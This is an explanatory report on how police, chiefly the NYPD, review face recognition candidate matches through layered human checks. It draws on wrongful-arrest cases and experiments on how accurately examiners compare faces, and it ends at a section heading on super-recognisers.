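# Human review of AI face matches in policing: how layered checks are designed and whether they catch errors

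## Police face searches and the case for layered human review

Police use a face search to try to identify an unknown person in a picture, often a still from a security camera. Face recognition software compares the picture with photographs of people the police already know and returns a list of lookalikes. The trained examiner who runs the search then decides whether any of them is the person in the picture. If the examiner thinks one is, the name goes to the detective on the case.

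Face searches sometimes identify the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to such errors by March 2026. Police forces reply that people decide who becomes a suspect, and that several people check each decision. The New York Police Department (NYPD) is a good case for examining that reply because it has published its procedure, and James O'Neill, then its commissioner, defended the practice in these terms in The New York Times in June 2019.

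### From a picture to a candidate list

Face recognition software does two jobs. In verification, it compares two pictures to check whether they show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Police searches are identification, or one-to-many matching, in which the software compares one picture (the probe image) with a whole collection (the gallery). The NYPD fills its gallery, which it calls the photo repository, with arrest and parole photographs, according to its current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026).

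The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how a face search works. A detector finds the face in the image, and the software crops it and shrinks it, commonly to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide. A neural network then converts the pixels into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs of each person, so that two pictures of the same person yield similar templates despite differences in lighting, age or expression. A comparator treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures how close two templates are, producing a single number called the similarity score. To search a gallery, most systems compute the score between the probe image and every photograph in the gallery, sort the scores, and return the top photographs in order as the candidate list.

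The score is easy to misread. Developers use their own scales (some run from 0 to 1, at least one from 0 to 19,000) and no standard defines what a value means, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. A low score may mean that the faces belong to different people, or that the probe image is out of focus.

Face searches work very well on good photographs. According to the National Academies, leading algorithms in 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. But a search can only return the right entry if the person is in the database.

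### Why most candidates are the wrong person

Whoever configures a search can usually set the number of candidates and a threshold, the minimum score a candidate must reach. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that benchmarks face recognition algorithms, gives an example with eight candidates, whose scores fall from 3.142 at rank 1 to 0.016 at rank 8. Without a threshold, an examiner reviews all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the examiner reviews only the top candidate, because the second scored 2.998.

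A search with a threshold can return an empty list. The National Academies explain that criminal investigators usually search without one, so the software returns a full list of faces however weak the resemblance. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that any probe image produces a top-ranked face. A false match is a candidate whom the software or a reviewer puts forward as the person in the probe image but who is someone else. If the list has 50 places and the gallery holds one photograph of each person, at least 49 of the candidates are false matches, and all 50 are when the wanted person is not in the gallery. The National Academies therefore put the false positive rate of the software alone at 100 per cent for searches of people outside the gallery.

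Police accept this because the true match sometimes ranks far down the list. In NIST's tests, two algorithms searched a gallery of 12 million using one heavily blurred photograph and placed the true match at ranks 16 and 42. No other algorithm found it. A strict threshold would have discarded those leads, but to use them an examiner has to reject the 15 or 41 strangers who scored higher. Lists in real cases can be much longer. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Michigan State Police had a list of 243 candidates in the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested, and that the examiner chose number 9.

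The examiner does not know beforehand whether the wanted person is in the gallery. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched a gallery of 12,926 men with ten copies of one face recognition model, trained separately and differing only in their starting values. When the man in a clear probe image was in the gallery, all ten copies almost always ranked the same face first. When he was absent, they ranked an average of 4.3 different men first. So the top lookalike for an absent person depends to a fair extent on which copy runs the search. Bhatta and colleagues suspect that such results come from incidental likenesses, such as a similar beard, expression or lighting. The difference was smaller after a severe loss of resolution, when the copies ranked an average of 3.6 different men first if the right man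 was present and 5.4 if he was absent.

Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes. The National Academies compare this to height, noting that the tallest person in a group of 10,000 will be taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000, though not by much. Argueta and colleagues add that the most important factor is how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men harder but barely affects searches for women.

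There is evidence that a threshold can filter out many of the wrong candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British test of software from a company that also supplies the NYPD, used a gallery of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches for people in the gallery, the right face came first every time. Across a wide middle range of thresholds, the software still found all of them, and searches for people outside the gallery returned nobody. But the pictures were good, with the face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues degraded their probe images until only five or six pixels separated the eyes. A threshold they had set on clear images then missed more than 98 per cent of the men who were in the gallery. The two tests used different software, so their results are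 not strictly comparable, but together they suggest why investigators with the worst pictures find a threshold least appealing.

Without one, the examiner has to do the sorting. The National Academies calculate the odds for an examiner who wrongly accepts 1 per cent of strangers. The chance of getting through 50 strangers without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of accepting at least one. For 200 candidates, the list length that the National Physical Laboratory assumed for British police searches, the same calculation gives 87 per cent. This overstates the danger of long lists, since faces near the bottom look less like the probe image and are easier to dismiss. Still, an error rate that is very low for a single pair of photographs can produce a high chance of error across a list.

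### Human in the loop and layered checks

A process has a human in the loop when an automated result takes effect only after a person has decided on it. Police face searches meet this definition because a candidate list has no effect until an examiner picks someone from it. But the definition requires very little of the examiner. Someone who glances at the top face and clicks meets it just as well as someone with a sharp image, plenty of time and freedom to reject every candidate. The Federation of American Scientists argues that human confirmation is not sufficient, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors tend to fall on the hard cases.

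A layered check is a more demanding idea. Several people examine a result one after another, and the designers expect each of them to fail some of the time. The protection comes from the next person catching what the last one let through. The catch rate of a review step is the share of the false matches reaching it that the step rejects. If N false matches enter a process with three steps, and the catch rates are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the number that come out at the far end is

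N × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃).

How much a layer of review adds depends on whether it makes mistakes on different cases from the layer before it. Under this formula, two steps that each catch 90 per cent of false matches would let through 10 in 1,000, and a third would cut that to one. But each catch rate applies only to the cases that reach that step. The false matches that get past an examiner are likely to be the closest lookalikes, and the same resemblance may fool a colleague. If a second reviewer who catches 90 per cent of false matches in general catches only half of those the first reviewer accepted, the two steps let through 50 in 1,000 instead of 10.

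### O'Neill's defence

O'Neill's article appeared while some American cities were moving to ban police use of the technology. Biometric Update's *NY Police Chief argues facial recognition improves safety without infringing rights* summarises the process he described. The software produces potential matches, and an examiner in the department's Facial Identification Section assesses them and chooses the best one. Then "detectives and seasoned supervisors" review that choice and affirm or dispute it. The officer who asked for the search continues the investigation only after this review. The National Interest's *Facial Recognition Meets the Fourth Amendment Test* quotes O'Neill as saying that the team will "provide only a single such lead to the case detective". In this single-lead handoff, the detective does not see the other candidates.

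He also said that the gallery contained only arrest photos, and that examiners turned to social media only after finding a possible match, for example to look for clothing that a suspect wore during the crime. He said the unit did not search with sketches, but it sometimes edited probe images by substituting a generic feature or mirroring part of a face.

O'Neill called the search a "limited and preliminary step" and said that a match is never enough for an arrest (Weiss, 2019). At a public event that summer, he said, "We're not locking up anyone based on a facial recognition hit" (City & State, *O’Neill*). Police call a match an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a warrant.

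His figures were for 2018, when detectives made 7,024 requests. The unit returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, about a quarter of the total, and just over half of those (998) had led to arrests by the time he wrote. Reviewers may well have rejected a lookalike in some of the other 5,173 cases, but the totals do not separate these from cases in which the image was unusable or the person was not in the gallery, so they do not show how cautious the reviewers were. An arrest also does not establish that the match was correct.

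O'Neill also compared face recognition with the eyewitnesses police would otherwise rely on. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 71 per cent of the wrongful convictions documented by the Innocence Project, an organisation that works to overturn them, and he argued that appropriate use of face recognition makes such mistakes less likely. That could be true even if the layers of review caught few errors.

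The department has kept to the same position since. When it announced its written policy in March 2020, the NYPD (2020) described a match as "merely a lead". A question-and-answer page, the NYPD's *Facial Recognition*, lists 9,850 requests and 2,510 possible matches for 2019, almost the same proportion as the year before. On the same page, the department responds to studies that found some software less accurate on Black and Asian faces and on women, partly by saying that the software has improved and that multiple human reviewers must analyse its suggestions before a detective is told of them. When a council member asked about false positives at a city hearing in February 2025, officials again cited multiple layers of human review, according to citymeetings.nyc's *False positive rates and addressing misidentification in facial recognition* (2025).

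### The defence as six premises

Neither O'Neill nor the department sets the case out as a formal argument. Put in that form, it runs as follows.

1. A trained examiner can tell a false match from a true one.
2. Examiners judge the faces for themselves and do not simply follow the software.
3. A second reviewer catches false matches that the first one missed.
4. The reviews take place, and a supervisor can refuse a proposed match.
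5. Passing on one lead, instead of the whole candidate list, limits the harm an error can do.
6. The detective tests the lead with independent evidence before arresting anyone.

Therefore few of the software's errors reach an innocent person.

Some of the premises matter more than others. If detectives reliably tested every lead and dropped the bad ones, weak review inside the face recognition unit would mostly waste time and bring some unwelcome attention to the people wrongly named. Similarly, examiners who almost never erred could make up for careless detectives. The claim about second reviewers is weaker on its own, because the second reviewer is usually another examiner, who needs the same skill and the same independence from the software as the first.

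All six make empirical claims, but they need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can measure how well examiners tell faces apart, how much a second opinion adds, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. Audits and records can show whether reviews happen. A written rule can give supervisors the power to refuse, but it doesn't show how often they use it.

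The last two premises also depend on definitions. Whether a single lead limits harm depends on whether "harm" means police visits to the other people on the list or harm to the one person whose name goes forward. Testing a lead requires corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the crime and does not derive from the face match. People can disagree about what derives from the match. A witness's identification of the suspect in a photo line-up is disputed, for example, since the suspect is in the line-up only because of the search.

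The conclusion can also be tested against evidence, once someone defines "few" and specifies the total. An error rate of 1 per cent among the 1,851 possible matches in 2018 would mean that detectives received about 19 wrong names. The same rate among the 998 arrests would mean that about ten people were arrested in error.

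## The steps between a software match and a detective

The NYPD sets out its review process in two documents. Patrol Guide procedure 212-129, dated March 2020, lists 16 numbered steps in the department's manual for officers. The Impact and Use Policy, which city law requires the department to publish, was revised on 4 February 2026. Both documents list the same roles in nearly the same order, but they assign some of those roles different tasks. The documents do not show whether staff follow the steps. In November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

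An invented case helps show what each person can and cannot catch. Suppose a man robs a phone shop in Queens and a ceiling camera records his face. New York police have never arrested him, so the gallery has no photograph of him, but it does have one of Daniel Cole, who looks a lot like him. Every candidate the software returns will be a false match, so the correct result is a report of no match.

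### From the request to the candidate list

The detective uploads a still from the video, with a case number, and asks the Facial Identification Section for a search. She has the full video and the shop assistant's description of the robber, so she knows more about the robbery than anyone else who will handle the request. This also means that nobody in the unit is well placed to notice if she submits a still of the wrong person. If she picks a frame showing the customer who stood behind the robber, the examiner and every later reviewer will look for the customer.

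A supervisor in the unit gives the request a number and assigns it to an examiner, who first checks its purpose. The NYPD allows searches for suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. It also allows searches to identify the dead, people who cannot identify themselves and arrested people without valid identification, and to deal with an imminent threat to public safety. The check can stop an officer from looking up a stranger for private reasons. It can't detect an incorrect match, and it doesn't screen out minor cases, because any crime qualifies.

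In 2020 the examiner had to record the result of this check on the purpose of the search. Under the current policy the examiner still makes the check, but the detective whose purpose is being checked records the result.

The examiner then chooses the probe image from the pictures the detective sent. If none is good enough, the examiner sends back an image rejection report and the detective can submit others. This is the best time to refuse a poor picture, because nobody has yet seen a promising face on a candidate list. But the NYPD doesn't define "unsuitable" in either document. It sets no minimum number of pixels between the eyes, for example. Examiners might therefore disagree about whether to reject the still from the phone shop, which shows the robber from above with a cap shading his forehead.

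### Altered and substituted pictures

Later reviewers depend on the picture used in the search, and the unit has sometimes changed or replaced it. In April 2017 a store camera in New York recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The still was heavily pixelated and showed only part of his face, and a search with it produced no useful candidates. An examiner thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. The unit then searched with a clear photograph of Harrelson from the internet and picked someone from the new list as a match for the man in the store. Police eventually arrested that person for petty larceny. The unit also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to search for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

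In the Harrelson case, the examiners were looking for a match to the suspect rather than the actor, so human judgement did come between the software and the arrest. But the software had chosen the candidates for their likeness to Harrelson, so the suspect could appear on the list only if the software also rated him as similar to the actor. Because the examiners already thought the suspect looked like Harrelson, any of the actor's lookalikes was likely to seem a fair match for a blurred picture of the suspect. A second reviewer with the same picture would have had little basis for correcting that impression.

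Other edits added parts of other people's faces to the suspect's photograph. By 2018 the unit had pasted a model's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth, replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet, and merged photographs of two similar-looking people into one probe image. It had also used software that builds a three-dimensional model of a partly visible face and fills in the rest using the measurements of an average face.

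Face recognition software cannot distinguish which features in an edited picture belong to the suspect. A reviewer who compares a candidate with that picture has the same difficulty and may count the model's lips as a point of likeness. A reviewer who checks the original image can avoid that error, but the NYPD doesn't specify in either document which version colleagues and supervisors should use.

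The NYPD's current, much stricter rule lets examiners crop a probe image, rotate it or correct its brightness, but not materially alter it or enhance it "in a manner that affects biometric identifiers". That appears to rule out adding lips or eyes from another photograph. The department's April 2021 policy placed no such limit on editing in its rules for searches. Searching with an actor's photograph was already hard to reconcile with the 2020 procedure, which defines a probe image as a picture of an unidentified person that the detective obtained from a witness, a victim or another reliable source. Harrelson's identity was known, and his photograph came from an internet search.

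### The comparison and the background check

Suppose the examiner in the phone shop case accepts the still and doesn't edit it. The software returns its list, with Cole third. The examiner compares each candidate with the robber, looking at features such as the eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin and hairline, and at any scars, marks or tattoos. The examiner already knows why the detective wants the search and how the software ranked the candidates.

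The comparison can eliminate a candidate whose face visibly differs from the robber's, perhaps in the shape of an ear, but it can't reveal differences the camera didn't record. If Cole and the robber differ mainly in the height of their foreheads, the cap hides it. The NYPD sets no minimum number of matching features and no scale for how sure an examiner must be.

If the examiner settles on Cole, the next step is a background check. The 2020 procedure describes this as an evaluation of how reliable the potential match is, using what is known about the candidate and the details of the investigation. The check can catch errors that comparing the two faces would not reveal. For example, it might show that Cole was in jail on the night of the robbery and so could not be the robber.

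A candidate's height can help in the same way. Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search in a public lewdness case. The Chief reports that Williams told a television station he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Comparing his height with the victim's description should have raised serious doubt before the arrest.

But a candidate's record can also mislead. Everyone in the NYPD's gallery has an arrest or parole photograph, so every false match comes with some criminal history. The fact that Cole has one is therefore no evidence that he robbed the shop. If he has robbed two phone shops before, that might be evidence, and it gives the detective a reason to look at him. But it has no bearing on whether the jaw in the picture is his, and an examiner who knows about the robberies may see more likeness in a blurred jaw than is there. This is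 a form of contextual bias, in which information about a case influences a judgement that should rest on the physical evidence alone.

It can also lead investigators to count one fact twice. Suppose Cole's earlier robberies should triple the odds that he is the robber. If the examiner lets them influence the face comparison, and the detective then adds them to the match, the odds could rise ninefold.

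One remedy is to keep the people who compare faces out of the investigation. An examiner who compares Cole's face and then researches his past is doing both the comparison and the investigation. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents the police chiefs of large cities, recommends in a 2021 guide that trained people not directly involved in a case run the search where possible. It presents restricted access to the software as a way to reduce contextual bias.

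### Who does the background check

In the 2020 procedure, the examiner does the background check at step 8 and sends the candidate to a colleague for peer review at step 9. The NYPD's April 2021 policy has the same arrangement. In the 2026 policy, the "requesting investigator", meaning the detective, does the check. This change isn't in the department's list of revisions, so "requesting investigator" may be a mistake for "facial recognition investigator".

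If the new wording is deliberate, there are good reasons for it. The examiner no longer needs to look into Cole's history, and the detective is better placed to compare his record with the details of the robbery. But if the detective tells the unit about the two earlier robberies before the peer review, the reviewers face the same source of bias as before. The unit could avoid this by asking her only whether anything rules Cole out.

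The new arrangement also gives the detective Cole's name before the review is finished, because she needs it to check his background. The policy describes this check first and introduces peer review with the word "next", so she would learn the name before any second reviewer had looked at the match. Yet elsewhere in the policy the department says that several reviewers analyse a suggestion before a detective hears of it. A definition in the policy puts peer review before the background investigation, but even in that order she would have the name before the supervisor approved the match. A later refusal would stop the official report, but she would still know about Cole.

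### The colleague and the supervisor

In peer review, another examiner checks the match, or several do under the wording of the 2026 policy. The colleague knows that the first examiner has already picked out Cole as a possible match. The NYPD doesn't specify whether the colleague also sees the full candidate list, the first examiner's reasons or the results of the background check. The colleague may notice a detail, such as the shape of an ear, that a tired examiner overlooked. Peer review is less likely to help if Cole and the robber look alike to most people, and it cannot show that the detective chose the wrong frame.

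The supervisor reviews the match last, knowing that an examiner chose Cole and that the choice has gone through peer review. The supervisor is therefore well placed to notice a missing background check or a picture the unit should have rejected. It is harder to notice that the faces belong to different people, because the supervisor is looking at the same poor still as everyone else. If the supervisor approves the match, the examiner prepares a possible-match report.

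In both documents, a supervisor who rejects a candidate directs staff to keep looking. The detective receives a no-match report only if staff find no candidate the supervisor will approve. This makes sense when the wanted person is somewhere on the list. If the picture is blurred, he may rank well down the list, and an examiner who stopped after one refusal could easily miss him.

Sending the examiner back to the list is riskier when the wanted person is not in the gallery, because after Cole is rejected the list contains only other strangers. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor refuses 80 per cent of false matches, and that the examiner proposes a new candidate after each refusal, up to three in total. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the supervisor approves one of the candidates and sends the detective a wrong name is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Neither NYPD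 document limits how many candidates an examiner may propose.

### The report and what can follow it

The possible-match report contains the probe image and a notice that the match is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or a search warrant. The detective must investigate further. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that such warnings have not prevented wrongful arrests.

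The listed contents do not include Cole's place on the candidate list, the weaknesses of the still or any doubts that a reviewer raised, so the detective may not learn whether the unit thought the match was excellent or barely good enough. The 2020 procedure also requires the examiner to put the "search results" in the case file. That phrase could refer only to the outcome, but if it means the full candidate list, the detective might be able to see the other names too.

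If the unit reports no match, the detective continues the investigation and may look for better pictures to submit for another search. Another search is reasonable when a sharper picture exists, but if the person is not in the gallery, each new search adds to the risk that the software will return a stranger who looks like a convincing match.

Detectives have also obtained names by other routes. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, describes how police came to arrest Trevis Williams in *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). A detective's request to the Facial Identification Section produced no match. A few hours later, the same detective recorded a possible match and attributed it to that unit. According to the Society, the department's records show that the match came from the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division.

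In this case, the examiners had declined to put a name forward, but that did not protect Williams. The lawyers don't know how the second unit found a candidate. It may have changed the search or used a different set of photographs. The 2020 procedure requires the intelligence branch to follow an "analogous" process, but doesn't specify who in the branch must compare the faces or approve the result.

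The Legal Aid Society also describes a face search by the city's fire department. In June 2024 a fire marshal emailed an NYPD detective the results, which pointed to a man who had graduated from a particular high school. The judge in the resulting case found that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", because the police did not permit such a wide search.

The NYPD requires its staff to get approval from senior officials before searching outside the photo repository. In 2020, either of two officials could give it. The 2026 policy lists three officials joined by "and", which, read literally, means all three must approve. In that policy, the NYPD does not specify whether a detective also needs approval to use results that another agency obtained with its own software.

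### Detroit and Honolulu

Detroit explicitly requires reviewers to agree. Under the city police's directive 307.5, *Facial Recognition* (2023), an examiner who finds a lead must get at least one other examiner and a supervisor to agree, and all of them must sign. According to Detroit's March 2024 presentation, the second examiner reviews the candidate first, the supervisor sees it only if the second examiner agrees, and the detective receives a report only if the supervisor approves. Either examiner or the supervisor could therefore stop Cole's name from reaching the detective.

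The NYPD is less clear about what happens when a colleague disagrees. The 2020 procedure requires the examiner to submit the candidate for peer review, but lists only the supervisor's agreement as a condition for sending the report. The 2026 policy refers to a "difference of opinion", which could include a colleague's objection, but the supervisor still decides what to do next.

Detroit's signatures make it possible to identify who accepted a false match. They don't show how carefully each person looked, or whether the second examiner formed an opinion before learning the first examiner's. The directive calls the examiners' agreement corroboration, but the second examiner is judging the same two faces and adds no separate evidence about the crime.

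Detroit's 2019 directive already included the rule, but the city's police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a false match, in a case the ACLU describes. If staff followed the rule, two examiners and a supervisor all accepted the false match.

A later version of the directive focuses more on the picture and the report. It is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which ended Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest. The unit must reject a request unless it concerns a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion. It must also reject a request without reasonable suspicion that the person in the picture had a role in the crime. The robbery of the phone shop would qualify, but the theft of beer in 2017 would not. Requiring the detective to explain the person's role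 might also reveal that she submitted a bystander's face by mistake, if the examiner asks how she knows the person was involved.

Detroit's directive doesn't prohibit enhancing the probe image, but it requires the unit to disclose any enhancements. The report or an accompanying form must show the original picture and any enhanced version, and identify problems such as low light or a partly hidden face. It must also give the date of the candidate's photograph, and the number and dates of any other photographs of him in the database. A reader of a report on Cole could then ask whether he resembles the robber in all his photographs or only in one. The form also has a field for whether the candidate was incarcerated, which makes that part of the background check harder to forget.

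Detroit handles far fewer searches than New York. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) lists 27 searches and 15 possible matches in 2024, down from 102 and 40 the year before. The NYPD received about 27 requests a day in 2019. Three careful reviews of each proposed match would take Detroit little time but would be a considerable burden in New York.

The written process in Honolulu is shorter. An analyst compares the faces and, after finding a viable candidate, writes a report for the detective. The Honolulu Police Department mentions no second examiner in its policy, or supervisor who must approve the match. If the analyst mistook Cole for the robber, Cole's name would go straight to the detective.

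Honolulu requires the analyst to describe the comparison and explain the conclusion. Detroit's 2023 directive had a similar requirement, but the NYPD doesn't list an explanation among the contents of its possible-match report. A detective who reads that a match rests mainly on a hairline can see how weak it is and check whether the offender was wearing a cap.

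## Whether examiners can recognise a false match

The police defence begins with the claim that a trained examiner can tell a false match from a true one. An examiner has usually never met the person in the probe image or anyone on the candidate list, and comparing photographs of strangers is much harder than recognising someone familiar. The claim sounds plausible because most people can easily recognise a friend, even in a crowd or in a blurred photograph from twenty years ago.

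### Why strangers are hard to match

*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* defines face matching as the direct comparison of images without having learned the face beforehand. Recognising a familiar face, by contrast, involves memory.

Two pictures of one person can look less alike than pictures of two different people. In the invented phone shop case, the sister of Daniel Cole, the innocent lookalike, has seen him laughing, ill, unshaven and in bad light, so she knows how much his face varies and which parts of it stay the same. An examiner has only a still of the robber and an arrest photograph of Cole. If the robber's face looks narrower, he may be a different man, or he may be Cole after losing weight or standing closer to the camera. The examiner can't tell which without knowing how Cole's face varies.

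The average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of face comparisons wrong, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Some people score almost perfectly and others do barely better than chance.

Matching faces every day for work doesn't seem to make people much better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. On a separate test, they were no more accurate than students. A few officers were very accurate, but this was unrelated to how long they had worked there or how much training they had received.

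### Candidate lists from real software

The passport officers in that study compared one photograph with one person, whereas a police examiner compares a photograph with a list of candidates. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test to use candidate lists from working software. For each photograph from a passport application, commercial software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million passport holders. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

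In the first experiment, 36 students could look at each list for as long as they liked. They answered correctly for 45 per cent of the adult applicants, whose older photographs were taken almost ten years earlier on average. They did worse with teenagers and children.

The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and compared three groups. The 48 untrained people got 47.6 per cent of the lists right, and the 24 passport officers, who checked lists like these as part of their daily work, got 48.1 per cent. Rejecting every list would have scored 50 per cent. The seven forensic examiners, who analyse faces in detail when the passport office suspects fraud, got 69.1 per cent.

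The forensic examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that he or she was absent. This is encouraging for the police defence, since wrongly picking a stranger is the error that endangers innocent people. But there were only seven examiners, and they still got almost a third of the lists wrong.

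### The selection effect

These lists were harder than the ones in earlier experiments. In a 1999 study that White and colleagues describe, participants searching for a face among ten photographs made errors 30 per cent of the time. The age of the passport photographs explains some of the difference, but not why people did so badly on lists that contained only strangers, because ageing makes the right person harder to find but doesn't make the wrong ones harder to reject. White and colleagues attribute this to the software, which had chosen the strangers from a database far larger than any researcher could have searched by hand.

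Face-matching software ranks people by resemblance, so the innocent people an examiner sees are those who look most like the suspect. Because of this selection effect, an error rate measured on ordinary pairs of strangers will understate how often examiners make mistakes on the software's matches.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and collected pairs of different people whom the software rated as similar. They sorted the pairs by how rarely two different people score that high. In the easiest group, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people scored as high. In the hardest group, between one in 100,000 and one in a million did.

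801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people. They wrongly answered "same person" for 8.5 per cent of the easiest pairs and 21 per cent of the hardest. Their errors on the hardest pairs also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a police force's choice of software can make its examiners' work harder.

A larger gallery tends to produce candidates who are harder to tell apart from the person police are looking for. Suppose the robber isn't in the gallery, each photograph shows a different stranger, and the software returns ten candidates. In a gallery of 10,000, about ten strangers will rank in the top one in 1,000 for similarity to the robber, and they fill the list. In a gallery of 1 million, about 1,000 strangers will be that similar, but the ten on the list will all be at around the top one in 100,000 or higher.

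| How rare the resemblance is | Untrained reviewers who wrongly accept it | Expected number on the list, gallery of 10,000 | Expected number on the list, gallery of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 9 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 0.09 | 9 |
| Rarer than 1 in a million | not tested | 0.01 | 1 |

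If an untrained reviewer judged each face separately at these error rates, they would wrongly accept an average of 0.9 people from the first list and 2.1 from the second. This assumes the untested face is no harder than the row above it. The exact numbers are only a rough guide. Edakoth and colleagues used the most similar pairs in each group, which raises the error rates, but also much better pictures than police usually have. A real examiner would also put forward at most one person at a time. Even so, with lists of the same length, the larger gallery more than doubles the expected errors.

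White and colleagues found a hint of the same effect among passport holders. Participants did slightly better with applicants who weren't white (52 per cent against 48), although people often find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match. The researchers suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more people to search for a white applicant's double. They made this comparison after the fact.

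Strict thresholds are still useful despite the selection effect. Raising the threshold from the one-in-1,000 level to the one-in-100,000 level removes about 99 of every 100 false matches, while the reviewers' error rate on the rest rises only about two and a half times, so far fewer false matches get through in total. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches they see, about 79 per cent instead of 91 per cent. A police force that tested its examiners on easy lookalikes would therefore overestimate how many of the difficult ones they stop.

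The untrained volunteers reached 79 per cent partly because they tended to answer "different people". They recognised only 67 per cent of the pairs that did show the same person. A reviewer who rejected every match would catch every false one, so a catch rate means little without the share of true matches that the reviewer accepts.

### Specialists, students and algorithms on the same faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, people had seconds to look at each list, but forensic examiners may spend days on one comparison. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave examiners more time in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The test had 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and eight showing different people. Specialists had three months to complete it with their usual tools,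 while students did it in one sitting.

Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers scored participants by the probability that they rated a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The median score was 0.93 for 57 forensic examiners and 0.68 for 31 students. Fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but none with faces, scored 0.76. Thirteen super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability and usually no formal training, scored 0.83. Thirty facial reviewers scored 0.87. Reviewers make faster and less rigorous comparisons than forensic examiners, including comparisons that produce leads in criminal cases. The NYPD examiners' work sounds more like the reviewers', so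 the forensic examiners' score may overstate how well a police unit would perform.

Individual results varied widely. Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The fact that a professional made a comparison is therefore only limited evidence of its quality.

Forensic examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the highest same-person rating to pairs of different people 0.9 per cent of the time, or in about four of roughly 450 judgements. That is reassuring for courts, where an examiner might testify to a strong match. But a police unit that only wants a lead might also act on a rating of +1 or +2, and the 0.9 per cent figure doesn't include mistakes at those ratings.

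The researchers also tested four algorithms on the same pairs. The oldest, from 2015, did as well as the median student. The best, from 2017, scored 0.96 and beat 73 per cent of the face specialists. Algorithms have improved since, and *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes them as at least equal to the best humans.

Combining answers improved scores a great deal. When the researchers averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately, the median score reached a perfect 1 with four forensic examiners or three super-recognisers. Combining one forensic examiner with the best algorithm also gave a median of 1, better than combining two forensic examiners. A perfect score is less impressive, though, on a test of only 20 pairs.

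In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, the same researchers (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2018 results and an older test with 84 pairs to see when it is worth combining a person with software. Combining two judgements worked best when both judges were about equally accurate. On the older test, the algorithm scored 0.947, and people who scored up to about 0.09 below it could still improve the result. Most people who scored lower than that made it worse. When the researchers combined each participant's judgements with the algorithm's, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone.

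A police search offers less scope for this kind of gain. In these experiments, the researchers chose the pairs, so the algorithm's score was new information about each one. In a search, the software selects candidates for their high scores. Any stranger at the top of the list would have a high score too, so counting it again as support for Cole would add little, and the examiner has to notice something the software missed.

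People may be able to recognise a false match. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that human experts and algorithms disagreed about which faces were similar, even when they were about equally accurate overall.

### Super-recognisers

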